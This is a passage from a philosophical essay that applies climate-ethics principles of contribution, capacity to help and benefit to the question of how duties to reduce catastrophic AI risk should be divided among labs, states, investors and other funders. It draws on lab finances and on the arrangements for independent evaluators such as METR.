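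The macro-version of "polluter pays" handles this easily by charging the two labs together for the 10% and then dividing the bill, presumably in half. Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, reach a similar conclusion from the example of soldiers ordered to shoot an innocent prisoner. Each soldier can be nearly certain that another will fire, but Hiller and Heitzig argue that this should not reduce any soldier's responsibility. They therefore do not let an agent's responsibility depend on how likely others are to act.

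Replacement is also rarely complete. If B is a year behind, A brings the danger forward by a year and takes away a year in which researchers could have worked on reducing it. A owes something for that even if B would certainly have created the same danger later. Competition makes it expensive for A to wait, but A still chooses whether to wait, so premise 3 holds.

A better defence is that the lab is safer than its rivals. Suppose that lab A's model carries a 4% risk and lab B's a 10% risk, and that A keeps B out of the market by building first. The world is then safer than if A had stayed out. Barry and Cullity (2021) describe a related case, in which a man wants to go boating, which would release a toxin into a river and cause one expected death from cancer downstream. His neighbour Ned is about to make an equally polluting trip. The man pays Ned to stay at home and then goes boating. The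 river is no dirtier than if he had stayed at home and let Ned go, but Barry and Cullity think that he acts wrongly. They compare the outcome with a river that has neither boat on it, so stopping Ned does not count in his favour.

Brian Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, agrees about this case if nobody can clean the river, because the man would be using Ned's bad intentions to justify a trip that benefits only himself. Berkey adds that another person's bad intentions can sometimes justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. For example, when a bystander injures an attacker to save the victim, the victim's interest justifies the injury. A lab that really builds AI to protect the public from a worse lab can make the same argument, though the more the lab earns from building, the harder the argument is to believe.

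Even if the defence works, it shows only that A may build the model. The model still carries a 4% risk, which A causes and so must manage, just as a doctor who rightly prescribes the safer of two dangerous drugs must still watch for side effects.

### Customers and misusers

Labs build models because people pay for them, and many of the worst outcomes would happen only if someone misused a model. Either fact might seem to shift responsibility away from the labs.

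Climate ethics has a parallel dispute over whether to charge emissions to the producers of goods or to their consumers. In 2004, about 23% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels came from making goods consumed in another country. Mittiga (2019), in *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, would charge the consumers. He argues that factories emit to satisfy demand, and that customers who prefer the cheapest goods are in effect asking for dirty production. Rich consumer countries also designed the trading system that lets firms move their dirtiest work abroad. He grants that producers bear some responsibility, since they could use cleaner methods or lobby for stricter rules, but a firm that cleans up alone loses business. He thinks the causal shares of the two sides can't be separated, so he chooses between them on fairness, effectiveness and cost.

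For AI, those considerations favour charging the companies instead. Mittiga thinks it fairer to charge consumers for emissions because consumption rises with wealth, so the rich would pay. In AI, the companies and their investors are richer than most of the users, who include schoolchildren. AI risk also does not rise steadily with use, whereas emissions rise fairly steadily with consumption. Millions of people drafting emails add almost nothing to the chance of catastrophe, while one group designing a weapon may add a great deal, and a model could escape from a lab before it has any customers. Customers ask for a capable product and usually cannot see how carefully the lab tested it. They may still pay something, because labs would pass on part of any charge in their prices.

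A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen is far more to blame than the lab, but the lab is still partly responsible, because holding one agent fully responsible for an outcome doesn't rule out holding others responsible too. Hiller and Heitzig describe a case in which one person may load a gun before handing it to another, who may then fire it at an innocent victim without knowing whether it is loaded. They hold the second person fully responsible for firing even if the gun was empty, and the measure of responsibility they eventually adopt also assigns full responsibility to the first person if that person loaded it.

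A lab differs from the person who loads the gun because it gives its model to many people with good purposes. Its contribution to the harm therefore depends on whether it could foresee the misuse and which safeguards it left out. Saeri and colleagues note that holding developers responsible fits product liability law, which places responsibility on those closest to the design choices. They add that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard in the model can reduce many risks at once. This last point concerns who is best able to reduce the risk, which is a separate ground for duties.

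### Measuring a lab's contribution

Charging labs in proportion to their part in the risk requires measuring that part, and AI has no unit for this as convenient as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Climate negotiators can at least add up each country's past emissions. Hiller and Heitzig concede that this total is easy to calculate and explain, but object that damage does not rise in proportion to emissions, since an ice sheet may start to collapse once warming passes a threshold.

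Compute is the nearest equivalent. It is fairly easy to record, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. But two labs can use the same amount of compute with very different care. Labs also use compute to test their models and study how to control them, so a charge on all compute would make safety work more expensive.

Another possible measure of a lab's contribution to the risk is whether it was the first to develop a dangerous capability. The first lab exposes the world to a new danger and shows its rivals that the capability can be built, but the second may do more harm if it copies the capability without the safeguards. Charging labs for being first would also give them a reason to hide what their models can do.

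A third possibility is to count the release of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the lab cannot recall it. Releasing the weights of a truly dangerous model would be a large contribution to the risk by any standard. But if the weights of an equally capable model are already public, another release may add little risk, which brings back the problem of overdetermination. Open weights also let outside researchers look for flaws.

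One could instead ask experts to estimate the risk from each lab directly. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers on the basis of such estimates. The experts would include the developers themselves, and a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest and careful answers. The estimates could account for compute, safeguards and release policy together. But experts disagree enormously about AI risk, and honest answers can still be wrong.

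### A formal measure

Hiller and Heitzig offer a way to turn estimates of risk into degrees of responsibility. They try four versions, of which the third is the most useful here. It starts from a single decision. A scenario fixes everything that the agent does not control and cannot put a probability on, including what other agents do. In each scenario, one finds the lowest chance of disaster that the agent could still achieve before the decision, and the lowest it could achieve afterwards. The risk the agent takes is the largest increase in any scenario:

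risk taken = maximum over scenarios of (lowest achievable chance after the choice − lowest achievable chance before it)

An agent's backward-looking responsibility is the sum of the risks it took in all its decisions.

Suppose that Lab A is careful and Lab B is not, and that neither knows what the other will do. The chance of catastrophe depends on both:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
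| A holds back | 0% | 10% |
| A builds | 4% | 12% |

If B holds back, A's decision to build raises the lowest achievable chance from 0% to 4%. If B builds, A raises it from 10% to 12%. A's score is the larger increase, 4 percentage points. B adds 10 points if A holds back and 8 if A builds, so B's score is 10. The scores add up to 14, which is more than the 12% risk when both build, so they can't be used directly as shares of the bill. Dividing the bill in proportion to the scores would charge A about 29% and B about 71%.

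The measure is attractive because it gives careful labs lower scores and doesn't lower a lab's score when a rival would have created the same risk anyway. In the earlier example, where either model alone creates a 10% risk and the second adds no further risk, each lab scores 10.

This measure counts the worst scenario in full, however far-fetched, so a lab can defend itself by imagining a scenario in which holding back is the dangerous choice. Suppose building adds 4 points of risk in one scenario, while holding back adds 6 in another because a reckless rival fills the gap. The lab then scores 4 if it builds and 6 if it does not, so it cannot avoid responsibility. Hiller and Heitzig's fourth version counts only the risk above that of the least risky option. Under that version, the lab would score nothing for building, and nobody would be responsible for the 4 points. Hiller and Heitzig see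 no reasonable measure that avoids both results.

For remedial duties, the third version seems better. It would be harsh to blame a lab that had no safe option, but a remedial duty does not require blame. It is reasonable to ask a lab that chose the lesser danger to help reduce that danger.

No formula sets the level of risk above which a party owes something. Caney observes that "polluter pays" needs an account of how much each person may emit before owing anything. Page mentions a proposal by the charity Oxfam to exempt two tonnes of carbon dioxide per person a year. Nobody has set a comparable allowance for AI risk. An allowance of zero is probably the most defensible, because the people exposed have not agreed to any of the risk, and a lab that adds very little would owe very little.

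### Whether payment buys permission

If labs pay for the risk they cause, they may come to think they have bought the right to keep causing it. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) describes the equivalent claim about flights and cars, that an average American could emit more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year with a clear conscience by spending $210 on offsets.

There is a serious argument that paying to remove risk can sometimes make it permissible to impose risk. In another of Barry and Cullity's cases, the man's boat releases 100 units of the toxin while a machine on board removes 100 units from the river. The people downstream are as safe as if he had stayed at home, and Barry and Cullity think it is permissible for him to go, as does Berkey. If a lab could pay for research that removed as much risk as its model added, the public would be no less safe and would have the benefits of the model.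 A lab that got no credit for such research would also have less reason to fund it.

But no such machine exists for AI. Even the huge spending in Jones's baseline case removes only a third of the risk. The model is dangerous as soon as it is ready, but the research may not succeed until years later, if at all.

In a second case from Barry and Cullity, the people downstream hire the man to remove 100 units of the toxin. He does so, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. He cannot count the clean-up as an offset, because he already owed it to them. Labs are often in this position. Even if OpenAI had delivered all the compute it promised to safety research in 2023, it could not have used that compute to justify a new danger. Whatever a lab owes for the models it has already released cannot also offset the risk from the next one.

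A lab might instead fund work that makes its rivals' models safer, which resembles paying Ned to stay at home. Barry and Cullity give no credit for this. Berkey would give some, but only if the man could have gone boating permissibly anyway. If he can either run the machine for $100 or pay Ned $100, Berkey doubts that the choice matters much. A lab has no equivalent of the machine, so it seems to get no credit on either view.

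The journal version of the offsetting paper, *Carbon Offsetting* (2024), goes further, arguing that emitting and then offsetting never has quite the same result as not emitting, and that the net result isn't the only thing that matters morally. People should offset the emissions they cause, but they still have a duty to cut them.

The same combination of duties seems right for labs. A regulator deciding whether a lab may train a new model should consider safeguards that work on that model, because they reduce the risk the lab would impose, but not how much the lab has given to research in general.

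## Being able to help as a ground for duties

A man walking past a pond sees a child drowning. He did not push the child in and has never met the family, but he can pull the child out if he wades in and ruins his shoes. Nearly everyone agrees that he must. This case, which the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in 1972, is the basis of the argument for the capacity principle. If someone is in grave danger and an agent can remove the danger without unreasonable sacrifice, the agent ought to do so, regardless of who caused it.

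The principle matters most when those who caused a danger cannot or will not deal with it. Suppose someone threw the child in and ran away. The culprit should compensate the rescuer for the ruined shoes, but the child needs help before the culprit is found. Similarly, a lab may go bankrupt after releasing a dangerous model, or may refuse to pay. And no lab causes the part of the pandemic risk that exists without AI. Caney uses "the Remainder" to mean the part of the climate burden that "polluter pays" does not cover. He assigns it to wealthy states, companies and individuals, and the wealthier they are, the more they owe.

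Dividing costs by capacity also avoids some of the difficulty of measuring contributions. UNU-WIDER's *Climate Finance* points out that charging polluters means comparing the real world with a hypothetical one in which countries had limited their emissions. Without rapid industrialisation, even developing countries might have been poorer in that world, so nobody can say with confidence what the polluters owe. The article proposes dividing the cost by capability instead. It uses John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in the world. People who did not know which country they would live in would want a system that protected the most vulnerable countries.

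This advantage is only partial for AI. Caney notes that a rich country can pay for sea walls without knowing who warmed the planet, but preventing warming requires knowing which activities cause it and by how much. Nearly all the useful work on catastrophic AI risk is prevention, so a wealthy government that wanted to help would need to know what makes a model dangerous, and the labs hold much of that knowledge.

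### Money, knowledge and authority

Who is most able to help depends on what the help requires. If someone is drowning in a deep pond, one bystander may be rich enough to buy a boat, another may be able to swim, and a third may be a police officer who can order a boat owner to lend his. The ability to reduce AI risk can likewise mean money, skill or authority. Persson and Hedlund group all of these under one principle, and they acknowledge that it is hard to compare the abilities of states, companies and individual consumers.

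Among companies, those that sell chips and computing power seem best able to pay. Seven of them, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought about $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in one private sale in November 2026, and labs spend much of the money they raise on these suppliers' products and services. Rich states can raise still more through taxes.

Labs have technical knowledge and access to the models, which are grounds for giving them duties to reduce risk. University researchers may be just as skilled, but they can't examine a model that its maker has not released. Persson and Hedlund add that the relevant experts include people who know ethics or political science, whom a lab is less likely to employ in large numbers.

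States' authority to compel others is a reason to assign duties to them. A lab can stop its own training run but not a competitor's, and a chip maker can refuse a sale but cannot send in inspectors.

An agent can sometimes turn one of these capacities into another. A funder can hire researchers, and a state can pass a law that gives them access to a lab. But this takes time, and Coefficient Giving already has more promising projects than people to carry them out. For AI, then, the capacity principle seems to favour dividing the work among several agents over assigning it all to one.

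### How much a lab can actually spend

Anthropic's IPO gives the clearest recent evidence of a lab's ability to pay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares closed their first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. One per cent of that is about $17.5 billion, nearly ten times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

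A company cannot spend its market value, though. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, and the shares belong to investors. Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026) reports that the shares fell on the second day of trading. The fall cut the company's valuation by roughly $150 billion, more than Anthropic raised in the whole flotation, but left its bank balance unchanged. A company's value and income can also diverge widely. Anthropic's accounts for the first nine months of 2026 record a net loss of $104 billion, of which $94.3 billion was an accounting adjustment made mainly because the company had become more valuable. Over the same months, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

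The money Anthropic can spend came from investors. It received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from the private sale, before expenses (Anthropic 2026). Mowshowitz estimates that it already had about $131 billion, for a total of nearly $250 billion. One lab could easily fund Shulman and Thornley's list of AI measures, which would cost $1 billion a year, or less than half a per cent of that total. But even the richest lab could not sustain the $310 billion a year that Jones recommends, which would use up all of Anthropic's money in under ten months.

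Much of this money is already promised to others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the year after September 2026, and that Anthropic may have to pay for some capacity even if it does not use it.

The company also made an operating loss of $567 million from July to September on revenue of almost $17 billion. The prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. A fair measure of a lab's ability to pay would count what it has before it decides how much to spend on growth, just as we would judge a person's means by their salary and not by what is left after they buy a larger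 house. An official who looked only at profit would wrongly conclude that Anthropic could afford nothing.

Market value still shows how much more a company could raise. Anthropic could issue new shares, though this would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. It also cannot easily claim that the law forces it to put shareholders first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders' company also holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors could not vote down a large safety budget by themselves.

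### Caney's four objections

Caney considers four objections to "ability to pay", and the most natural is that it makes people pay for something that is not their fault. Norway, for example, is rich and has no frontier lab. Caney replies that every option puts a burden on somebody blameless. If the rich don't pay for the Remainder, either the poor pay or nobody does and the victims bear the harm. Of these groups, the rich have the least reason to complain because they can pay without giving up anything they reasonably need. The reply is at least as strong for AI. A rich country can build sea walls for itself and leave others to flood, but no country could use its wealth to escape human extinction, so Norway would be paying partly for its own protection.

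Another objection is that the principle ignores history. Caney accepts this and revises the principle so that people whose wealth came from endangering the climate pay more than equally rich people whose wealth did not. He imagines one person from each group objecting to a tax. Both can say that it would discourage wealth creation and restrict their freedom, but only the person whose wealth did not come from endangering the climate can add that she is entitled to her wealth because she acquired it justly.

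Applied to AI, this would require more of a lab than of an equally rich shipping company. The lab would also find it hard to use the argument about wealth creation, since slower growth in frontier AI might itself lower the risk. But much of a lab's market value reflects profits that investors expect from models it has not yet built, and a test of how wealth came about hardly applies to those profits.

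The shipping company might then ask why it should pay anything at all. Caney answers that if the person sitting next to you falls seriously ill, you should help if you are well placed to, even though you did not cause the illness. His argument does not depend on Singer's much stronger claim that people must keep giving until giving more would hurt them more than it would help the recipient. He also argues that harming people is wrong because it stops them pursuing their fundamental interests, and that anyone who cares about those interests has a reason to protect them as well as not to damage them.

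Caney limits the duty to what is not too demanding. A share of $1 billion a year is plainly within that limit for a rich company or state. It is less clear whether 8% of GDP would be, although Jones bases that figure on what the protection is worth to the people who would pay for it.

Finally, a critic could ask why only climate injustice should count, when a fortune from the slave trade is no better earned than one from coal. Caney agrees and widens the principle again, so that wealth from any injustice carries a greater duty. Applied to AI, this would have the odd result that a lab that had grown rich partly by copying books without permission would owe more towards preventing a catastrophe, even though the copying added nothing to the danger. So would someone with a tobacco fortune. Caney can accept this because the principle covers only what "polluter pays" does not, but he gives no formula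 for how much more the unjustly rich should pay. In practice, it would be hard to defend charging AI companies different amounts because of wrongs unrelated to AI.

Caney also considers whether the principle lets people postpone the work, since later generations will probably be richer. The equivalent argument for AI is that it makes sense to wait because better models will soon do safety research cheaply. Caney replies that prevention costs less than repair, and that it is wrong to knowingly let an injury happen and plan to compensate for it later. Early work may not be cheaper in AI, because research tools are improving quickly. But the point about compensation is decisive for extinction, which leaves nobody to compensate. Waiting is also riskier when the technology is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concludes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration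 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

### Duty brings influence

Persson and Hedlund describe an association whose annual meeting makes the board responsible for the association's finances but denies it any say over economic activities. They call this both immoral and irrational. Whoever assigns a responsibility has to grant the influence needed to fulfil it. Assigning responsibility for AI safety to the most capable actors would therefore give more power to those who already have the most.

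They also use this link to answer the complaint that the capacity principle punishes people for having acquired skills, arguing that responsibility brings a say in what happens as well as a burden. But the more convincing this reply is, the more serious the worry about power becomes. A lab with the duty of making AI safe could ask for more chips, an early look at new rules and perhaps permission to coordinate with its competitors. Each request might be reasonable, but together they would give a few companies a public mandate on top of their commercial strength.

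The worry has much less force against a duty to pay. An agent needs only as much influence as its responsibility requires, and paying does not require control over how others spend the money. A lab could pay into a fund whose trustees it does not choose. If it picked the researchers itself, it would gain influence over what they studied. The worry is harder to answer when only the lab can do the work, such as testing a model before release.

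### Who checks the lab

A lab that tests its own model has a large financial interest in the result. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same report. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may well have been accurate, but the wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy imposes extra rules once AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress. Anthropic told investors in November that it might imminently reach that point.

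In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company to check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR may publish its conclusions without a company veto, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

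Anthropic says that it and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows what access to a lab's internal data can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

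That is a respectable reason, since speeding up competitors could raise the risk. But a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same reason, and readers cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement instead of relying on Anthropic's alone.

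Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's judgement is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. More staff and stricter conflict-of-interest rules could fix much of this, but a lab can't fix the lack of authority with another voluntary promise. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, whose right to be there comes from the law. Evaluators would likewise need a state's authority to have access that a lab couldn't withdraw.

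### Whether a lab can slow down alone

Persson and Hedlund note that almost everyone accepts the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic is willing to admit evaluators unilaterally, but it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A lab could use the principle to argue that it has no duty to slow down alone, and if it really cannot do so, that seems right.

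A lab that says it cannot pause could mean several things. It can stop a training run, and OpenAI survived its two-week pause in August 2026. A longer pause might lose a lab its customers, but that would not make pausing impossible, and the loss excuses the lab only if it is unreasonable given the danger. The lab may also mean that its pause would not make the world safer because others would carry on. This is a better argument, because if it is true, the lab cannot achieve what the duty is meant to achieve. But it excuses the lab only from pausing. The lab can still pay for research, test its models, admit evaluators, support binding rules and offer to slow down if others do. What it owes if they refuse is a separate question.

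The labs also created some of this inability themselves. Anthropic says in its filing that meeting its $900.9 billion of commitments depends on growth in its customers and revenue, which makes a long pause much harder to afford. Amodei says the company must order computing power years before it knows how much revenue that power will bring, and that ordering too little would send customers to competitors. This explains the contracts but does not fully excuse their effect, because someone who gives up the means to fulfil a duty cannot then use the lack of those means as a defence.

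An agent's ability to help can also grow. Persson and Hedlund argue that if there are independent moral reasons for an agent to carry more responsibility, the agent may have a duty to become able to carry it, and others may have a duty to help. They are thinking mainly of groups with little say over AI, but the argument applies to states and labs too. A government that cannot judge a lab's safety tests should hire people who can. Labs that cannot safely slow down alone should work out how to slow down together, including how each could check that the others had slowed.

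The duty to help needs a limit, because otherwise everyone who might someday be useful would have to train as an AI researcher. Persson and Hedlund would weigh the importance of the task against the burden on the individual, so that the most able people do not carry an unreasonable share of it. There is also a danger that a lab could use the duty to justify building the most powerful models, by arguing that it has to build them to learn how to make them safe. This argument may sometimes be right, since some dangers might appear only in very capable systems. But before a lab trains a more dangerous model for the sake of safety, it should have to show that doing so will prevent more harm than it causes, and that it could not learn enough from models that already exist.

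## Benefiting as a ground for duties

Caney would ask more of people who grew rich by endangering the climate than of people equally rich for other reasons. The benefit principle goes further and bases the duty on the gain itself, even for someone who did not cause the harm and is no richer than their neighbours.

Climate ethicists turned to this idea because the "polluter pays" principle leaves much of the cost of climate change uncovered. García-Portela (2022), in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, puts emissions from before 1990 at 48.6% of all the carbon dioxide people have emitted since 1750. Many of those emitters are dead, and few could have known the effects, but they left behind roads, houses and technology that make their heirs richer. Atkins, in *Have You Benefitted from Carbon Emissions?*, gives the simpler example of a slave owner who frees his slaves just before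 he dies and whose relative inherits the plantation. The heir never owned a slave, but the freed people live nearby in severe poverty, and it seems clear that he owes them something.

Some evidence suggests that people act on this intuition. *Information about historical emissions drives the division of climate change mitigation costs* describes a game in which one generation of players made their fictional countries rich by emitting carbon, and the next inherited the wealth and bargained over the cost of the clean-up. When the second generation knew this history, those who followed high emitters offered to pay more. They may have felt guilty on their predecessors' behalf, though, so the result does not show that the benefit itself motivated them.

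### Three versions of the principle

The political philosopher Daniel Butt starts from the list of connections that Miller thought could give someone a remedial duty, such as having caused the problem or being able to solve it. In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, he adds benefit to the list with a story about four farmers, A, B, C and D, who each need 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. A works from dawn to dusk and harvests 700 kilos, while the others take it easy and harvest 200 each. One year, D secretly diverts an underground river towards her own land, but she makes a mistake and the water goes to B. B harvests 400 kilos, C and D harvest nothing, and D kills herself.

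In Butt's example, C will starve unless A or B gives her 200 kilos of food. Neither of them caused her plight, and A can spare more, so under the capacity principle A should give it. Butt thinks B should, because B's extra 200 kilos came from the same act that ruined C. He argues that if we refuse to undo the effects of an injustice because we benefit from them, we cannot sincerely condemn it.

Page's version can apply even when no one has acted wrongly. It draws on the law of unjust enrichment, under which a person who receives a payment by mistake has to return it. According to Heyward's *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?* (2021), Page requires only some feature that makes the gain unjust. For example, the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide belongs to everyone, and rich countries used up more than their share, even if by accident.

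A third version treats the beneficiary as a free rider. Gosseries, in *Emissions historiques et free-riding*, borrows the philosopher David Gauthier's distinction between free riders and parasites. A shipowner who steers by a lighthouse without helping to pay for it is a free rider, while a factory owner who vents waste gas over his neighbours is a parasite, because he makes other people bear the costs of his activity.

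Gosseries then imagines three islands. America pollutes, Europe buys American goods but emits nothing, and Bangladesh trades with neither and suffers floods. The Europeans pay a price that covers all of America's costs, but nobody pays for the floods, so the Europeans are free-riding on Bangladesh. They would still be free-riding if a tidal wave destroyed America the next day. Gosseries argues that Americans alive today are in the same position as the Europeans, with their dead ancestors as the polluters.

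Gosseries seems to have become more doubtful since. In *Nations, Generations and Climate Justice* (2014), he concedes that assigning responsibility to descendants is complicated even on this approach. In *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits* (2024), Duus-Otterstrom criticises him for holding in a later book that emissions before 1990 do not affect present duties.

### Which gains count, and how much a beneficiary owes

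Some gains from other people's misfortune create no duty to them. Atkins imagines a builder who gets extra work after a hurricane. The builder owes the victims nothing special, so a gain can create a duty only if it comes from something people did. The losers must also not have agreed to what was done, since the winner of an election owes the loser no compensation.

It is harder to settle whether the act that produced the benefit must be wrong. Butt says it must. In *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, Barry and Kirby (2017) describe two villages that fish the same river. The upstream village stores large catches in the snow for years, and nobody has any reason to think the fish could run out. When the fish do run out, the downstream village goes hungry. Barry and Kirby think the upstream villagers should share their stores even though they did nothing blameworthy, and that descendants who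 inherit the fish should do the same.

More controversially, the beneficiary need not have chosen the gain. In an example from the philosopher Robert Fullinwider, a man's neighbour pays a construction crew to resurface a driveway, but an enemy of the neighbour switches the instructions and the crew resurfaces the man's driveway instead. Fullinwider thought the man owed nothing because he never asked for the work. Butt replies that the example is persuasive only because it seems to require the man to pay the full price. If the job cost £500 and the man would have refused it at that price but gladly paid £200, he owes £200, which leaves him no worse off than if the trick had never happened.

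Butt replies that the beneficiary owes no more than his net gain, measured by what it is worth to him. Gosseries also considers how much of the gain remains when the wrong is discovered. In his example, Roberto innocently buys 50 bottles of wine with forged banknotes he found under a carpet, and has drunk ten by the time the shopkeeper discovers the forgery. Gosseries thinks Roberto should return the other 40 or pay for them in full. For the ten he drank, he should probably pay for five, because he would not have bought the wine with his own money and he and the shopkeeper share the bad luck.

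Christian Baatz, another climate ethicist whom Heyward discusses, combines several of these conditions. A beneficiary pays only if those who caused the harm cannot fully put it right, and then pays

the smallest of: the net gain, the harm still to be remedied, and what the beneficiary can spare without becoming poor.

A net gain also has to be measured against a baseline. Some white-owned businesses in South Africa claimed they would have been better off without apartheid. If so, they made no net gain compared with a just society, but Barry and Kirby think the businesses still owed something out of the profits they made under the regime. Barry and Kirby therefore count a person as benefiting if a process puts them in a good position, even if they would have been better off had history gone differently.

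### Whether the gain itself matters

Critics of the principle suspect that something other than benefiting explains these examples. Luck egalitarians, who object to people being worse off than others through bad luck, can say that B should help C simply because B was lucky and C was not. Barry and Kirby answer with the example of a law firm whose senior members make it hard for women to get promoted. Some of the men at the firm benefit from this without knowing it. A luck egalitarian would be satisfied if those men gave up their gains to help any unlucky person, but they seem to owe something to the women at the firm in particular.

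This reply is weaker for catastrophic AI risk. If the danger is human extinction, everyone is a potential victim, and the same safety research protects them all. There is no group like the women at the law firm that beneficiaries could pay.

Haydar and Øverland (2014) argue in *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* that benefiting creates a strong duty only when other factors are present. One such factor may be that beneficiaries often prolong the harm by keeping what they gained, as Barry and Wiens (2014) argue. For example, the owner of a stolen bicycle goes without it for as long as someone else keeps it. This applies less to AI risk, because an investor who has made money from a lab does not hold anything that used to belong to the farmer in Malawi.

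The investor may still hold money that the lab saved at the farmer's expense. A lab that skips a necessary safety test gains what the test would have cost, just as a factory that skips a £1 million filter gains £1 million by polluting. This comparison is probably the best support for applying the principle to AI, but it also reduces the amount that counts as a gain from wrongdoing. Suppose an investor buys shares for $10,000 and sells them for $25,000, and that they would have sold for $22,000 if the lab had taken proper care. Butt's baseline is a world in which everyone acted justly, so by his measure she gained $3,000 from the lab's carelessness. On Barry and Kirby's broader view, the whole $15,000 could count.

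### Tracing the gain

García-Portela argues that the "beneficiary pays" principle faces some of the same difficulties as "polluter pays", though its defenders often present it as a way to avoid them. The principle holds that those who gain from emissions have duties to those harmed by emissions because the gain and the harm have a common source. So a flood's victims cannot establish a claim on the beneficiaries unless someone can show that emissions caused the flood.

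Her argument applies to compensating victims and to protecting particular places, but not to cutting emissions, because the case for cutting emissions doesn't depend on predicting where the next flood will be. Preventing an AI catastrophe is more like cutting emissions, so her objection is weak here.

A different tracing problem does apply to AI. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* points out that who counts as a beneficiary depends on the injustice in question, since the people who gained from past emissions are probably not the same people who gained from governments' failure to agree on a climate policy. In AI, the injustice could be that labs train dangerous models, or that governments let them do so without adequate rules. If it is the second, the beneficiaries would also include companies that avoided the cost of complying with such rules, even some that never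 trained a frontier model.

García-Portela also considers why it seems unfair to charge people for harm they could not have foreseen. One plausible reason is that people plan their lives around the money they expect to have, and an unexpected bill upsets those plans. If so, charging innocent heirs is also unfair, since they have planned their lives around their inheritance. She notes that people object much less to strict liability if lawmakers announce it in advance, because they can then decide whether to take part. This favours applying the principle to AI soon, because most of the gains have not yet arrived, and an investor who buys shares after a government announces a charge can allow for it in the price she pays.

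### Whether the principle is needed

Heyward doubts that climate ethics needs the benefit principle. Caney, for example, uses it to limit what innocently ignorant polluters owe, proposing that they pay no more than they gained. Heyward replies that a decent person who accidentally hurts someone asks how she can help, and does not first work out whether she profited from the accident. Capacity would therefore set a better limit than benefit.

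Baatz applies the principle only when polluters cannot pay. Heyward, drawing on Caney, objects that if people are not entitled to their gains, there is no obvious reason to let them keep those gains until the polluters have finished paying. Page gives the principle a leading role, partly because it is hard to trace harm from one country's emissions to another country's floods. But he explains the injustice of the gains by saying that rich countries used up the room for emissions, which cost poorer countries opportunities. Heyward points out that emissions records show who used up that room, so "polluter pays" would work just as well.

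She concludes that the choice is "double or quits". Either benefiting is a ground for duties alongside contribution from the start, or a combination of contribution and capacity can replace it. Barry and Kirby are more willing to accept several grounds that sometimes conflict, because values often conflict in politics and giving one of them up would be a large sacrifice for the sake of precision.

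### Winners from the danger itself

Heyward does leave the principle one possible role of its own, which concerns people who gain from climate change and not from burning fuel. Farmers in a cold country may enjoy a longer growing season, for example. Mintz-Woo and Leroux (2021), in *What do climate change winners owe, and to whom?*, divide such gains into two parts:

total gain = (gain from changing what one does) + (gain one would have had by carrying on as before)

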